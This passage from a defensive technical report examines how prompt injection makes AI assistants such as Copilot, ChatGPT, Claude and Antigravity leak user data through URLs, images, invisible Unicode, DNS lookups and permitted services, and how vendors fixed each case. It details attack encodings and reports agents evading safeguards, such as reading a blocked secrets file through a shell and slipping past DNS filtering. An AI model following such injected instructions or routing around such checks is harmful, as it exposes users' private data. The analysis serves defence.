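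Varonis advises developers to assume that any permitted domain that fetches user-supplied URLs could be used to leak data. Many features fetch such URLs, including link previews, image search, page translation and thumbnail generators. A developer can test each feature by giving it a URL on a server they control and checking whether a request arrives.

Such an audit is difficult when the list contains wildcards, as 11 of Microsoft's 29 entries did. An entry for every subdomain of Teams includes services that other departments run now or add later. A content security policy can name an exact server and a folder on it, so a page that needs only a set of icons can permit only the icon folder. According to *EchoLeak*, a strict policy should stop attacks that go through a permitted relay, but it will do so only if it is narrow enough to exclude the relaying function.

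The team that runs such a function can also restrict it. The SharePoint route was much less useful to an attacker than the Teams route because it fetched nothing until the victim signed in and accepted an invitation. A function could also require signed addresses, as GitHub's image proxy does, and refuse any address that its own software did not issue.

### Requests that do not come from the browser: Reprompt and CoSnitch

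Copilot can also open web pages itself, for example to summarise an article. Microsoft's servers send these requests, so neither a sanitiser for the displayed answer nor the page's policy affects them. Varonis used this route in two attacks on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Both began when the user clicked a link that contained a prompt and led to Copilot's own website.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes a safeguard that removed private data from a web address before Copilot opened it. The researchers told Copilot to fetch the same address twice, with a marker phrase in it. The safeguard removed the phrase from the first request but not from the second. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited the check to the first request to save time. The attacker's server could also reply with further instructions, and the exchange continued after the user closed the chat. According to Ars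 Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), the researchers obtained the user's name, location and details from past conversations. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by mid-January.

A developer can prevent this error by putting the check inside the one function that sends all outgoing requests. Retries, follow-up requests and regenerated answers then go through the check automatically. If the check is instead a step in handling the user's message, every new feature that sends a request needs its own copy, and somebody will eventually forget to add it.

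Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) used the same ability to open web pages, this time to send out the contents of a Gmail account that the user had connected to Copilot. The researchers converted the stolen text to base64, a standard encoding that represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A filter that looks for passwords in outgoing addresses will probably miss one in this form. *EchoLeak* recommends such filters, along with checks for unusually random strings. Those checks might catch base64 but would also flag many legitimate addresses. Because an attacker can always switch to another encoding, checking the destination is more reliable than checking the content.

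CoSnitch also depended on an undocumented setting in the web address that ran the prompt as soon as the page loaded. The researchers learned of the setting from Copilot, which mentioned it while explaining why prompts supposedly could not run automatically. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released the patches on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* adds that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers.

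### Invisible characters and terminal codes

The strictest sanitiser would turn every answer into plain text without links or images. Plain text cannot trigger a request in a browser, but it can contain invisible characters.

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a block of "tag" characters that mirror the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation marks. Most programs don't display them, but many language models can read and write them. An email can therefore contain instructions that its recipient can't see, and an answer can contain hidden data. That data stays in the answer until the user clicks a link that contains it or copies the answer into a public document.

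The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *Microsoft Copilot: From Prompt Injection to Exfiltration of Personal Information* (2024). An injected instruction made Copilot search for other emails and add what it found, in invisible characters, to a link that looked harmless. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link. Rehberger reported it early in 2024. By the time he published it that August, it no longer worked, and Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying such links. The link redaction that Aim Labs bypassed a few months later may have been part of that change.

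The security firm FireTail reported in 2025 that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted instructions written in invisible text in its tests, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. Google declined to treat the finding as a security flaw.

Unicode's standard methods of normalising text, which for instance give an accented letter the same form everywhere, leave tag characters in place. A sanitiser therefore has to delete them itself, preferably by keeping permitted classes of characters and dropping the rest. It also needs exceptions, because the flags of England, Scotland and Wales use tag characters, Persian spelling needs an invisible character that separates letters, and many emoji consist of several symbols with an invisible joiner between them. It can permit these characters in the sequences where they belong and delete them everywhere else.

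Programmers often use assistants in a terminal, a window that displays only text. Terminals also process control codes, short sequences that usually begin with an invisible "escape" character. These codes set colours and move the cursor, and in some terminals they can also place text on the clipboard or create a link whose caption hides its destination. Rehberger showed in *Terminal DiLLMa* (2024) that a prompt injection can make a model produce these codes and that a command-line program may pass them straight to the terminal.

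A terminal program can prevent this by replacing every control character in the model's output, except line breaks and tabs, with a visible symbol. The program's own code can still add colour after this step. Tool output needs the same replacement, because a file the assistant opens can contain the same codes. Cleaning text for the chat window or terminal does not protect text that another program will display later, such as the emails that Microsoft's agent Copilot Cowork sends.

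## Which web addresses an assistant may fetch: ChatGPT and Claude

An assistant that reads web pages has to send requests to strangers' servers. Its developers can turn off images and clean its answers, but they can't block these requests without removing web browsing. They can restrict which addresses the assistant may request. A list of permitted domains checks only part of the address, and at Superhuman and Microsoft the permitted domains stored or forwarded whatever data they received. OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted rules that cover the whole address. ChatGPT and Claude may open an address that already exists somewhere, but not one that the model has just composed. When the email assistant looks up claim deadlines under such a rule, it can't add the claim number to the address, so the request reveals only that somebody wanted the page.

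Both companies' early versions had the same weakness. An attacker could give the model many ready-made addresses and learn the secret from which ones it fetched.

### ChatGPT's url_safe check

Johann Rehberger, who later found the invisible-text leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, reported the image leak in ChatGPT to OpenAI in early April 2023. OpenAI had no bug bounty programme at the time, and he recalls that it showed little interest in fixing the problem. Microsoft fixed the same flaw in Bing Chat in May with a content security policy. ChatGPT still had the flaw in December, when Rehberger's server received a volunteer's conversation during a live demonstration.

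A first fix appeared the next day. According to *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, the ChatGPT web page now sent each image's address to an OpenAI service called `url_safe` before displaying the image. If the service returned "false", the page left the image out and the browser did not request it. Such a service can check each address separately and log attempted attacks. However, only OpenAI knew how `url_safe` classified addresses, whereas anyone can read a website's content security policy.

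Rehberger tried 36 addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit, and the service approved nine of them. It accepted an image called a.png but rejected one called d.png, for no reason he could see. He sent the word "hi" to his server as two images, and suggested that OpenAI limit each answer to one or a few images.

Another weakness was that the web page's own code called the service, so every other ChatGPT app needed code to do the same, and the iPhone app had none. Rehberger guessed that OpenAI had put the check in the page so that answers could stream without delay. He recommended moving it to OpenAI's servers, where it would protect all the apps.

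In October 2024 he reported a larger gap. The service approved addresses on windows.net, a Microsoft domain where any Azure customer can create storage and read the access logs. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes how he was still able to use this gap in 2025. By then the flaw was more serious because ChatGPT was including a summary of the user's recent conversations in the model's input, so instructions hidden in a PDF could send that history out in a single image address.

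OpenAI tightened `url_safe` around August 2025, which stopped these attacks.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Like Copilot, ChatGPT can open pages from its maker's servers. In September 2025 the security firm Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent. Such attacks gave ChatGPT a link to the attacker's server and had it append private data. Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026), a repost of an Ars Technica report, reports that OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT open addresses only exactly as given and refuse to add anything to them, even when told to.

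Radware reported a way around this rule on 26 September 2025. Radware's *ZombieAgent* sets out the attack:

1. The attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions and a list of web addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space.
2. The user asks ChatGPT to do something with her Gmail account, and ChatGPT reads the email along with the others.
3. The model finds the private data and opens the address for each of its characters in turn.
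4. The attacker reads the characters from the server's log.

ChatGPT never changed an address, so it followed the rule throughout. The model leaked the data through its choice of prepared addresses, as in the CamoLeak attack on GitHub. Rehberger had used this method to send "hi" almost two years earlier.

Requests sometimes arrive out of order, which would scramble a word. So Radware prepared a separate address for each character at each position, with one address for "a" as the first character and another for "a" as the second. Covering letters and digits in ten positions takes 360 addresses. Radware says this version worked every time, and Bugcrowd, the company that handles bug reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack.

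A channel that carries one character per request can still leak a lot of data if it stays open. OpenAI had tried to separate ChatGPT's memory, the notes it stores about a user between chats, from outside services such as Gmail by blocking access to memory in any chat that had already used such a service. Radware found that ChatGPT could still use memory first and then a service. A file that the user shared could plant instructions in the memory, and in every later chat ChatGPT would read the attacker's email and leak data before answering.

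OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user has supplied it in the chat.

### The public-index rule

On 28 January 2026 OpenAI described the general form of this rule in OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) and in a longer technical paper, "Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents". OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that moves through public web pages and records the addresses it finds, as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Whenever ChatGPT is about to open a page or load an image on its own, the following happens:

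1. OpenAI's software looks for the complete address in the crawler's records.
2. If it finds an exact match, ChatGPT fetches the page or image.
3. If it finds none, it either tells the model to try a different website or shows the user a warning and waits for her decision.

An address that the crawler recorded independently of the conversation can't contain a claim number that the model has just read in an email. If the model adds the number to a recorded address, the new address won't match any recorded one.

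Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes an exception. As Rehberger understands it, an address that the user types into a message counts as safe for the rest of the chat. Without this exception, ChatGPT would question a user who had just asked it to read a particular page.

OpenAI considered using a list of trusted websites and gives two reasons for not relying on one. One is that many reputable sites have redirects, which are links that forward the visitor to another site. If the software checks only the first domain, an attacker can use a trusted site's redirect to reach their own server. The exact-match rule handles this better because no crawler has seen a redirect link with private data in it.

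Lists of trusted domains can also fail because of simple programming errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to check only whether a web address began with a trusted domain name. According to Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052*, an attacker could register a longer domain that started with the same characters, and Claude Code might then contact it without asking the user. Version 1.0.111 fixed the check.

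OpenAI's other reason is warning fatigue. People visit far more websites than any list contains, so a strict list produces frequent false alarms, and users learn to click through them without thinking. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports a related argument from Anthropic, which prefers to set fixed limits on what an agent can reach rather than rely on permission prompts alone.

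The public-index rule reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Any crawler's records will lack many legitimate addresses, such as those for a news story published minutes ago, a shop's results for an unusual search, or a private link to a shared document. OpenAI doesn't say how often users see the warning. The warning shows the address, includes a note that the link may contain information from the conversation, and lets the user copy or open it. A careful user would notice her own name in the address but probably wouldn't recognise it in base64. Sending the model to another website is therefore a better fallback than the warning whenever that site has the same information.

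OpenAI claims only that the rule prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. A page can still mislead the model or the user, and OpenAI treats the rule as one of several defenses.

Independent evidence on ChatGPT as a whole is encouraging but limited. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested whether injected text could make models with tools send out a confidential value. ChatGPT leaked the value in none of 48 valid trials, while the model accessed directly through OpenAI's API leaked it in up to 100%. The study doesn't attribute the difference to any particular safeguard, so it may be due to the address rule, a filter or something else. If the trials were independent, no leaks in 48 trials is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

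The same study shows why a rule in code is better than an instruction. A confidentiality policy that told the model not to reveal the value "in any form" reduced the leak rate from 31.9% to zero. When the policy named specific forbidden behaviours but left out that phrase, the leak rate was 48.8%.

### What 36 indexed addresses can carry

The letter-by-letter method still works under the public-index rule if the crawler has recorded the attacker's addresses. The injected text only has to match each character to a page. Rehberger notes that any larger blog probably has 36 indexed pages already, and that OpenAI acknowledges the problem in its paper.

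By the capacity rule given earlier, a choice among 36 addresses carries log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or about 19.9 bits, so the attacker needs at least four requests. Three requests can distinguish only 36³ = 46,656 codes, while four can distinguish 36⁴ = 1,679,616.

| Addresses that the attacker can watch | Bits per request | Fewest requests for a six-digit code |
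|---|---|---|
| 9, as many as `url_safe` approved in Rehberger's 2023 test | 3.2 | 7 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 |

Spelling the code digit by digit takes six requests. To send it in four, the model has to convert it to base 36, which is easy if it can run a short program. As the first row shows, `url_safe` gained little by rejecting three-quarters of the alphabet, because the minimum rose only from four requests to seven.

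The rule protects documents quite well but short secrets, such as passwords, login codes and names, rather poorly. The freely chosen web address of 2,000 characters in the earlier table could carry 12,000 bits, more than two thousand times as much as one choice among 36 pages. Under the rule, a model spelling out an insurer's 250-word letter at one character per request would need roughly 1,500 requests, and somebody would probably notice.

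Rehberger also proposes that ChatGPT could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, so that reopening it would send no new request, or could refuse to open the same address twice in a session. Either restriction would disrupt simple spelling, because about 85% of random six-digit codes repeat at least one digit.

A better encoding gets around both. An attacker can request four different addresses out of 36 in 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 = 1,413,720 orders, enough for every six-digit code. If the requests also arrive in random order, the attacker needs six addresses, because there are 1,947,792 ways to choose six from 36. ZombieAgent uses separate addresses for each position, which also avoids repeats and takes only 60 addresses for six digits. Forbidding repeats does limit what 36 addresses can leak to about 140 bits per session, however long the session lasts. To send more, the attacker has to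 get more pages into the index.

OpenAI could close the channel for indexed pages by storing the text of each page when its crawler reads it and giving ChatGPT the stored copy, as an image proxy can do with pictures.

Stored pages also go out of date. Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool* describes a case involving Claude's page-reading tool, which keeps copies to save time. Asked about a limit in Slack's documentation, Claude kept giving 101 rows and 10,000 characters, though the page by then listed 201 rows and 20,000 characters. The writer concluded that an old copy was the most likely cause. An assistant could use stored copies for documentation and encyclopedias and fetch live pages only for news, prices and timetables, but each live request would reopen the channel.

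### Claude's web_fetch

Anthropic's rule depends on the conversation instead of an index. In September 2025 it gave developers a tool called `web_fetch`, with which Claude can read a page whose address it already has. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for developers, originally permitted addresses from these sources:

- messages from the user
- results from tools that the developer's own application runs
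- results of earlier web searches
- pages that Claude had already fetched

The tool refuses any other address, including one that Claude composed or that came from code it ran on Anthropic's servers. It also refuses addresses longer than 250 characters. Ordinary code enforces these limits. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, called this approach to safety particularly interesting. He also tried the consumer version of Claude, which refused composed addresses in the same way.

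But Willison saw a problem with the word "user", because the software treats whatever the developer's application places in a certain field as a user message. Many applications put retrieved emails or documents in that field together with the user's question. If the email assistant did so, every link in a stranger's email would count as an address from the user, and the assistant would be allowed to fetch the addresses on ZombieAgent's list. An application that delivered the emails as tool results would have the same problem.

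Developers can avoid this by tracking where each address came from. The application could accept an address the user typed and reject one from an email, even if both end up in the same message to the model. Anthropic's tool can't make this distinction because it receives the text after the application has combined it.

Anthropic acknowledges a remaining risk in its documentation and advises developers who handle sensitive data to turn the tool off, restrict it to safe domains or limit the number of fetches. These measures are all optional. By default, the tool strictly limits which addresses Claude may open, but it does not limit the number of fetches.

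The number of fetches matters because each choice of address can leak information. With 36 addresses to choose from, a limit of five fetches lets through up to 26 bits, which is more than a six-digit code contains. A limit of three lets through up to 15.5 bits, which is still enough to narrow a million possible codes to about 21. The limit applies to each request that the application makes to Claude, so the total over a long conversation can exceed it many times over. Developers who want a firm bound have to count fetches across the whole conversation.

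Some business customers have an arrangement under which Anthropic retains none of their data, but Anthropic notes that website publishers may retain any data in a web address that Claude fetches.

### The gap in July 2026

The last source on Anthropic's list was pages that Claude had already fetched. This let Claude follow links as a person does, from a table of contents to a chapter or from one page of results to the next, but it also let a website supply any number of new addresses.

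In *The Memory Heist*, Ayush Paul (2026) used this against claude.ai, the consumer assistant. Each day, Claude summarizes the user's recent conversations, and it includes the summary in every new chat. It can also search older conversations. Paul wanted an attack that needed only these features and web browsing.

Paul built a website for an invented coffee shop. The site showed its deceptive content only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a user who checked the page in a browser would have seen nothing odd. According to Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, Claude read on the page that AI assistants had to authenticate themselves by finding their user's profile, and that its tool could reach the profile only letter by letter. Each page linked to a further page for every possible next letter. Claude followed the links until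 the address contained the user's name, then spelled out his employer and home city in a similar way. Paul's screenshot of the conversation shows nothing suspicious.

The website had supplied every address Claude opened, so the tool permitted all of them. For the attacker, this design was also better than ZombieAgent's. The server could create each page when Claude requested it, so the attacker didn't have to prepare hundreds of addresses. The letters couldn't arrive out of order, because Claude had to load one page to find the link to the next. Each address was one character longer than the last, so none repeated. Rehberger's proposals would not have hindered this attack.

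OpenAI's index rule, in contrast, would have blocked this design, because the crawler would have had to record every path in advance. With 27 choices at each step, a ten-character name has about 200 trillion possible paths. An attacker would have to go back to a fixed alphabet of indexed pages.

*The Read-Only Lie*, a blog post by אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם about the attack, calculates how much information leaked. Each page offered 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, so each request carried about 4.75 bits. Leaking the name, employer and city took roughly 30 requests, or about 143 bits. The post reports that Paul had never told Claude his home city, which Claude inferred from the name of a hackathon at his school. Deleting a sensitive fact from an assistant's memory may therefore not be enough if the assistant can infer it from what remains.

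Anthropic closed the gap by removing the tool's ability to follow links in fetched pages. It paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already identified the problem internally. The fix is simple and easy to verify, but it makes browsing less useful. If a user gives Claude the front page of a manual, Claude can't follow a link to the right chapter. It has to search for the chapter, or the user has to paste the address.

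*The Read-Only Lie* suggests letting Claude follow links only on domains that the user names in the conversation. This would restore the behavior described in the manual and block a hostile site that Claude found by itself. It wouldn't protect a user who asked Claude to look at the coffee shop's website, because she would have named the attacker's domain. The post also suggests watching for a series of requests to one site in which each address is one character longer than the last. That would have caught Paul's attack early, but an attacker could switch to addresses of equal length.

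### Comparing the two rules

| | ChatGPT since January 2026 | Claude since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses it opens without asking | Those that OpenAI's crawler has recorded, and those the user has typed | Those the user has supplied or a web search has returned |
| What the rule guarantees | The model can't send data in a new address without the user's approval | The model can't send data in a new address |
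| What the user loses | Unindexed pages, or some time spent on warnings | Links from one page to the next |
| What can still leak per request | One choice among the attacker's indexed pages (5.2 bits for 36) | One choice among the attacker's addresses in the conversation (3.3 bits for ten search results) |

Claude's guarantee is slightly firmer because it has no warning that a tired user might click through. Its remaining channel is also narrower in ordinary use. An attacker who has 36 pages in OpenAI's index can use them against every ChatGPT user, but the same pages are useless against Claude until a search returns them or the user pastes them in. Further searches can bring in more addresses, so the channel can carry more than the 3.3 bits in the example. The comparison also assumes that the user's message contains only the user's own words. If an application mixes emails into that message,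 Claude's rule is weaker than OpenAI's, because an attacker can email a list of new addresses that no crawler has seen.

ChatGPT is more pleasant to use for research because it can move freely through the public web. For an assistant with access to a mailbox, the restriction on Claude seems worth the inconvenience, since most questions about email need one or two web pages at most. A developer could also combine the rules and let the assistant open an address only if the user typed it, or if it appears in both search results and an independent index. Allowing only a few fetches per website would then protect data better than banning repeat visits, because the limit works however the attacker encodes the data. An attacker with several websites could still get around it, so the total number of fetches per conversation needs a limit too.

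These restrictions don't help if some requests skip the check, as they did in Reprompt. Rehberger considers this the main practical risk at OpenAI, and the iPhone and Mac apps that lacked `url_safe` are evidence for his view. Assistants that run code also need separate network rules, because a program can contact a server without using the page-reading tool.

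## Network access for agents that run code: Claude Cowork and Google Antigravity

Coding agents and some office assistants can run commands in a shell, a text interface for starting programs. With a shell, an agent can write a program, run it and correct its own mistakes. But any program it runs can open a network connection. That connection doesn't pass through the chat window, so neither the sanitiser that cleans the agent's answers nor the policy the browser enforces can block it. The rules on which addresses ChatGPT and Claude may fetch don't apply to it either.

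Restricting the agent's tools one by one doesn't solve the problem. By default, Google's code editor Antigravity stops its agent from opening files that a developer has excluded from the shared code, because these files often hold passwords. In PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, the file-reading tool blocked access to such a file, so the agent printed its contents with a shell command.

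Developers can't rely on the model to notice a theft either. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine set-up steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so a detector for injected instructions had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's network and file access would have prevented the leak.

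### How an egress proxy works

An egress proxy is a program that all outgoing traffic has to pass through. Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment, with a proxy as the only exit. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* and an earlier post by Anthropic describe the design:

1. The operating system starts each command without direct network access. The same limit applies to every program that the command starts.
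2. A program that needs the internet contacts a proxy outside the sandbox and names the domain it wants.
3. The proxy looks for the domain on an allowlist.
4. If the domain is listed, the proxy makes the connection. If not, Claude Code asks the user.

Because the operating system enforces the first step, the agent can't avoid the proxy by switching to another tool or programming language. The sandbox also makes the agent less tiresome to use by reducing permission prompts, which Anthropic found fell by 84% in Claude Code. Anthropic also found that users approved about 93% of these prompts, which suggests that many had stopped reading them.

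### Name lookups as outgoing messages

A program that can look up domain names can leak data even if a firewall blocks its connections. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into the numeric addresses computers use to find each other. A program that wants to contact 4711.example.com first sends the whole name to a resolver, a server usually run by the network or the internet provider. If the resolver has no stored answer, it asks the name server for example.com. The owner of the domain controls that server and can read "4711" in the query. If that is a claim number, it has leaked before the program tries to connect.

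A domain name can have up to 253 characters. If 200 of them can hold data at 5 bits each, one lookup carries 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. The insurer's letter of about 1,500 bytes would then take 12 lookups.

It is safest to give programs in the sandbox no access to DNS. The proxy then looks up names itself, after checking that they are on the allowlist, so a name under the attacker's domain never reaches a resolver. Blocking only names that look suspicious is weaker, because an attacker can use shorter names and more of them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had got past DNS filtering during a training run.

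A proxy can also reopen this path. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a second entry point to the proxy in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which serves programs that can't use an ordinary web proxy and can carry name lookups along with other traffic. Codex closes this entry point in read-only mode because the proxy can't inspect the encrypted connections that pass through it.

### Claude Cowork: a permitted service and a stranger's account

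Claude Cowork is a desktop agent for office work that reads and edits files in a folder the user selects. It runs programs in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system. When Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026, the VM could connect only to domains on an allowlist. The list included api.anthropic.com, which software uses to access Anthropic's models and which Cowork needs in order to work.

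Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that files could leave through this address. Anthropic's service accepts file uploads as well as questions, and each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account. PromptArmor hid instructions and its own key in a Word document, in white one-point type. The user added the document to Cowork as a guide to analysing property files. Claude then followed the hidden instructions and used the key to upload a loan estimate with partial social security numbers to PromptArmor's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the domain was permitted, and Cowork never asked the user for approval.

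The demonstration used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a second test with a different document, the larger Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records in the same way. Rehberger had found the weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged his report but didn't fix the problem. After the new disclosure, Anthropic promised to update the VM, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

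Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a proxy inside the VM that reads requests to Anthropic's service. The proxy passes a request only if it carries a session token, a temporary credential that Anthropic issues to that VM, so an upload with someone else's key fails. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch an outside address, which could have let an attacker use them as a relay, like Teams or Bing in the Copilot attacks.

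Anthropic's servers couldn't have made this check, because a request with the attacker's key looks like normal use by another customer. Only software on the user's side can tell that the request came from Cowork. However, a program that gained administrator rights inside the VM might be able to tamper with a proxy placed there. A proxy on the user's computer but outside the VM would be harder to reach and could apply the same rule.

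The check covers only traffic from the VM. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that Cowork's web search and page-reading tool bypass its egress controls. Anthropic has also moved local connectors out of the VM, partly because they broke when the VM changed. These connectors link Claude to other software on the computer. They now run like any other installed program, so an administrator has to approve or block them separately.

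### What a proxy can check besides the domain

Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits every function the domain offers. A proxy can be more selective if it also checks the path after the domain name, the account, and the method, which distinguishes requests that retrieve data (GET) from those that send it (such as POST).

| What the proxy checks | What it blocks | What still gets through |
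|---|---|---|
| Domain | Unlisted servers | Uploads to a stranger's account on a listed service |
| Domain and method | Ordinary uploads, if only retrieval is allowed | Data in the address of a GET request |
| Domain, method and path | Functions that the agent doesn't need | A stranger's account on a function that it does need |
| Domain, method, path and account | Strangers' accounts | Anything that the user's own account can publish |

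Cowork needed the rule in the last row of the table. It has to send POST requests to Anthropic, so a rule that blocked all POST requests would have disabled it. A rule that restricted URL paths could have blocked file uploads, but only if Cowork never needed to upload files itself. Blocking POST requests also fails to prevent leaks if a server stores data from GET requests, as Google's did in the Superhuman case.

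A proxy can normally see only the domain of an encrypted request. To read the rest, it presents its own certificate, which the sandbox has to trust. It then decrypts the request, checks it and sends it on over a second encrypted connection. This takes more work to set up, and some programs reject the unfamiliar certificate. The proxy can also read every password that passes through it, which makes any flaw in it more serious. Anthropic calls its own allowlist proxy "the piece that failed", while the standard isolation software around it held.

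Claude Code's standard proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so Anthropic warned users in its October 2025 documentation about permitting broad domains such as github.com. Anyone can open an account on GitHub, so an injected instruction could supply a stranger's credentials there too. Docker's *Policies* describes a sandbox that allows finer control. It refuses all web traffic without a matching rule, and for unencrypted or decrypted requests, a rule can specify the method, path and query parameters. A sensible compromise is to write detailed rules only for services where strangers can have accounts, and plain domain rules for the rest.

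### Google Antigravity: a logging site on the default list

Antigravity, which Google released in November 2025, is a code editor whose agents can use a terminal and a browser. The browser lets an agent test the application it is building. An allowlist restricts which sites the browser may visit, but Google's default list included webhook.site, a public service that gives anyone a web address and shows them every request sent to it. Developers use the service for testing, but an attacker can use it to collect data without owning a domain or server.

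PromptArmor hid instructions in a web page about connecting to an Oracle product. When a developer gave Antigravity the page, the agent collected code and Amazon cloud credentials, added them to a webhook.site URL and opened it in the browser. This attack works only if the developer has switched on the browser tools, but PromptArmor found three other ways to get data out without them. PromptArmor used the recommended settings, which let the agent decide when to ask for approval. Antigravity also encourages people to run several agents in the background, so the user may not be watching.

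An empty default list would have stopped the browser from opening this address without the user's approval. The site was a poor default because it exists to show whoever creates an address the requests that strangers send to it, and Google could have learned this from the site's own description. At Salesforce, by contrast, the unsafe entry was a domain whose registration had lapsed unnoticed.

Google already knew about such leaks. Antigravity uses code that Google licensed from the maker of Windsurf, another editor. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Rehberger says he had reported several of the same flaws to Windsurf in May 2025, including a page-reading tool that needed no approval and image loading in the chat. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, notes that Google's page for bug reporters listed data theft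 and code execution through the browser agent as known issues. Google paid no reward for reports about them, though it said it was working on fixes. It had told an earlier researcher that the image leak was intended behaviour. PromptArmor published without notifying Google first because Google had already acknowledged the risk, and Antigravity showed new users a warning about it.

A vendor that classifies a flaw as known informs users that it exists and avoids paying for duplicate reports. The vendor also gives researchers less reason to look for new variants or to report them privately.

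By May 2026, Google's *Allowlist / Denylist* described the default allowlist as optional during set-up. Antigravity asks the user before opening an unlisted site. It also checks every site against a list of dangerous ones on Google's servers, and refuses access if it can't reach that list. This check makes a careless default less harmful, but the list can't include a server an attacker has just set up.

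Google has also added a sandbox for terminal commands. According to documentation quoted by the blogger DeepakNess, it was then off by default and available only on macOS. He turned it on but soon turned it off again because it kept asking him to run a command that repaired file permissions. CyberScoop reports that Google patched a separate flaw on 28 February 2026 that bypassed Antigravity's stricter Secure Mode. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) shows that the image route still worked in June, when it was used to steal a key after the user had approved a harmless-sounding description of the action.

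### The Silent Egress experiment

These cases show that a leak is possible, but not how often it happens or how well each defence works. Lan, Kaul and colleagues measured both on a small scale at eBay in *Silent Egress* (2026). Their agent used qwen2.5:7b, an open model with about seven billion parameters that runs on an ordinary computer. They placed a made-up secret in the model's input and asked the agent to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to send the secret to a server the team controlled.

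The researchers put the instruction in the page's title, its description, its main text or the text of a link. The agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and the instruction told it to send the secret in one request or in four parts. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The server received a request in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of these, the agent's final answer looked harmless, so a check on the answer would have missed the leak. In 120 further runs with ordinary pages, the server received nothing.

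Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable because it gave the small model more steps to get wrong. Requests arrived in 238 of 240 runs when the secret was whole and in 185 of 240 when it was split. But splitting also made the leak harder to spot, because the share of runs in which the first request revealed sensitive data fell from 97% to 26%.

Lan and colleagues report an even lower figure, 16%, for the first three requests together. This is impossible by their own definition, because any leak in the first request also counts as a leak in the first three. They also don't report how often all four parts arrived, so the experiment doesn't show how often an attacker would have obtained the whole secret.

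They then tested defences on the simplest attack, an undivided secret with the instruction in the main text:

| Defence | Runs in which a request reached the server |
|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 |
| A rule in the developer's instructions to ignore commands from web pages | 20 of 30 |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 30 of 30 |
| The rule and the tags together | 17 of 30 |
| Domain allowlist | 0 of 30 |
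| Filter for suspicious addresses | 0 of 30 |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 0 of 30 |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0 of 30 |

The allowlist result is the most convincing, because the model attempted the request in every run and the software blocked it every time. The test of the filter for suspicious addresses was easier, since the filter blocked paths containing "collect" and the paper's example attack used that word.

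The result for random-looking text is hard to interpret, because the model made no attempt in any of the 30 runs. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such text while the filter was active. But a filter that acts after the model has written a request can't normally influence what the model writes. This filter also checked only values longer than ten characters, and blocked those with more than 4 bits of entropy per character (a measure of how varied the characters are). The paper's example key has about 3.8 bits per character, so it would have passed, as would a four-character piece of any key. The team didn't test the filters against secrets split into pieces, the attack most likely to defeat them.

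Testing a small model on a local computer can show how a leak happens and whether a defence depends on the model's cooperation. A proxy that blocks unlisted domains does so whichever model sends the request, so that result should hold for larger agents. The percentages for the rule and the tags probably won't, because the model dates from 2024, its instructions were minimal and the secret was already in its context, all of which favoured the attacker.

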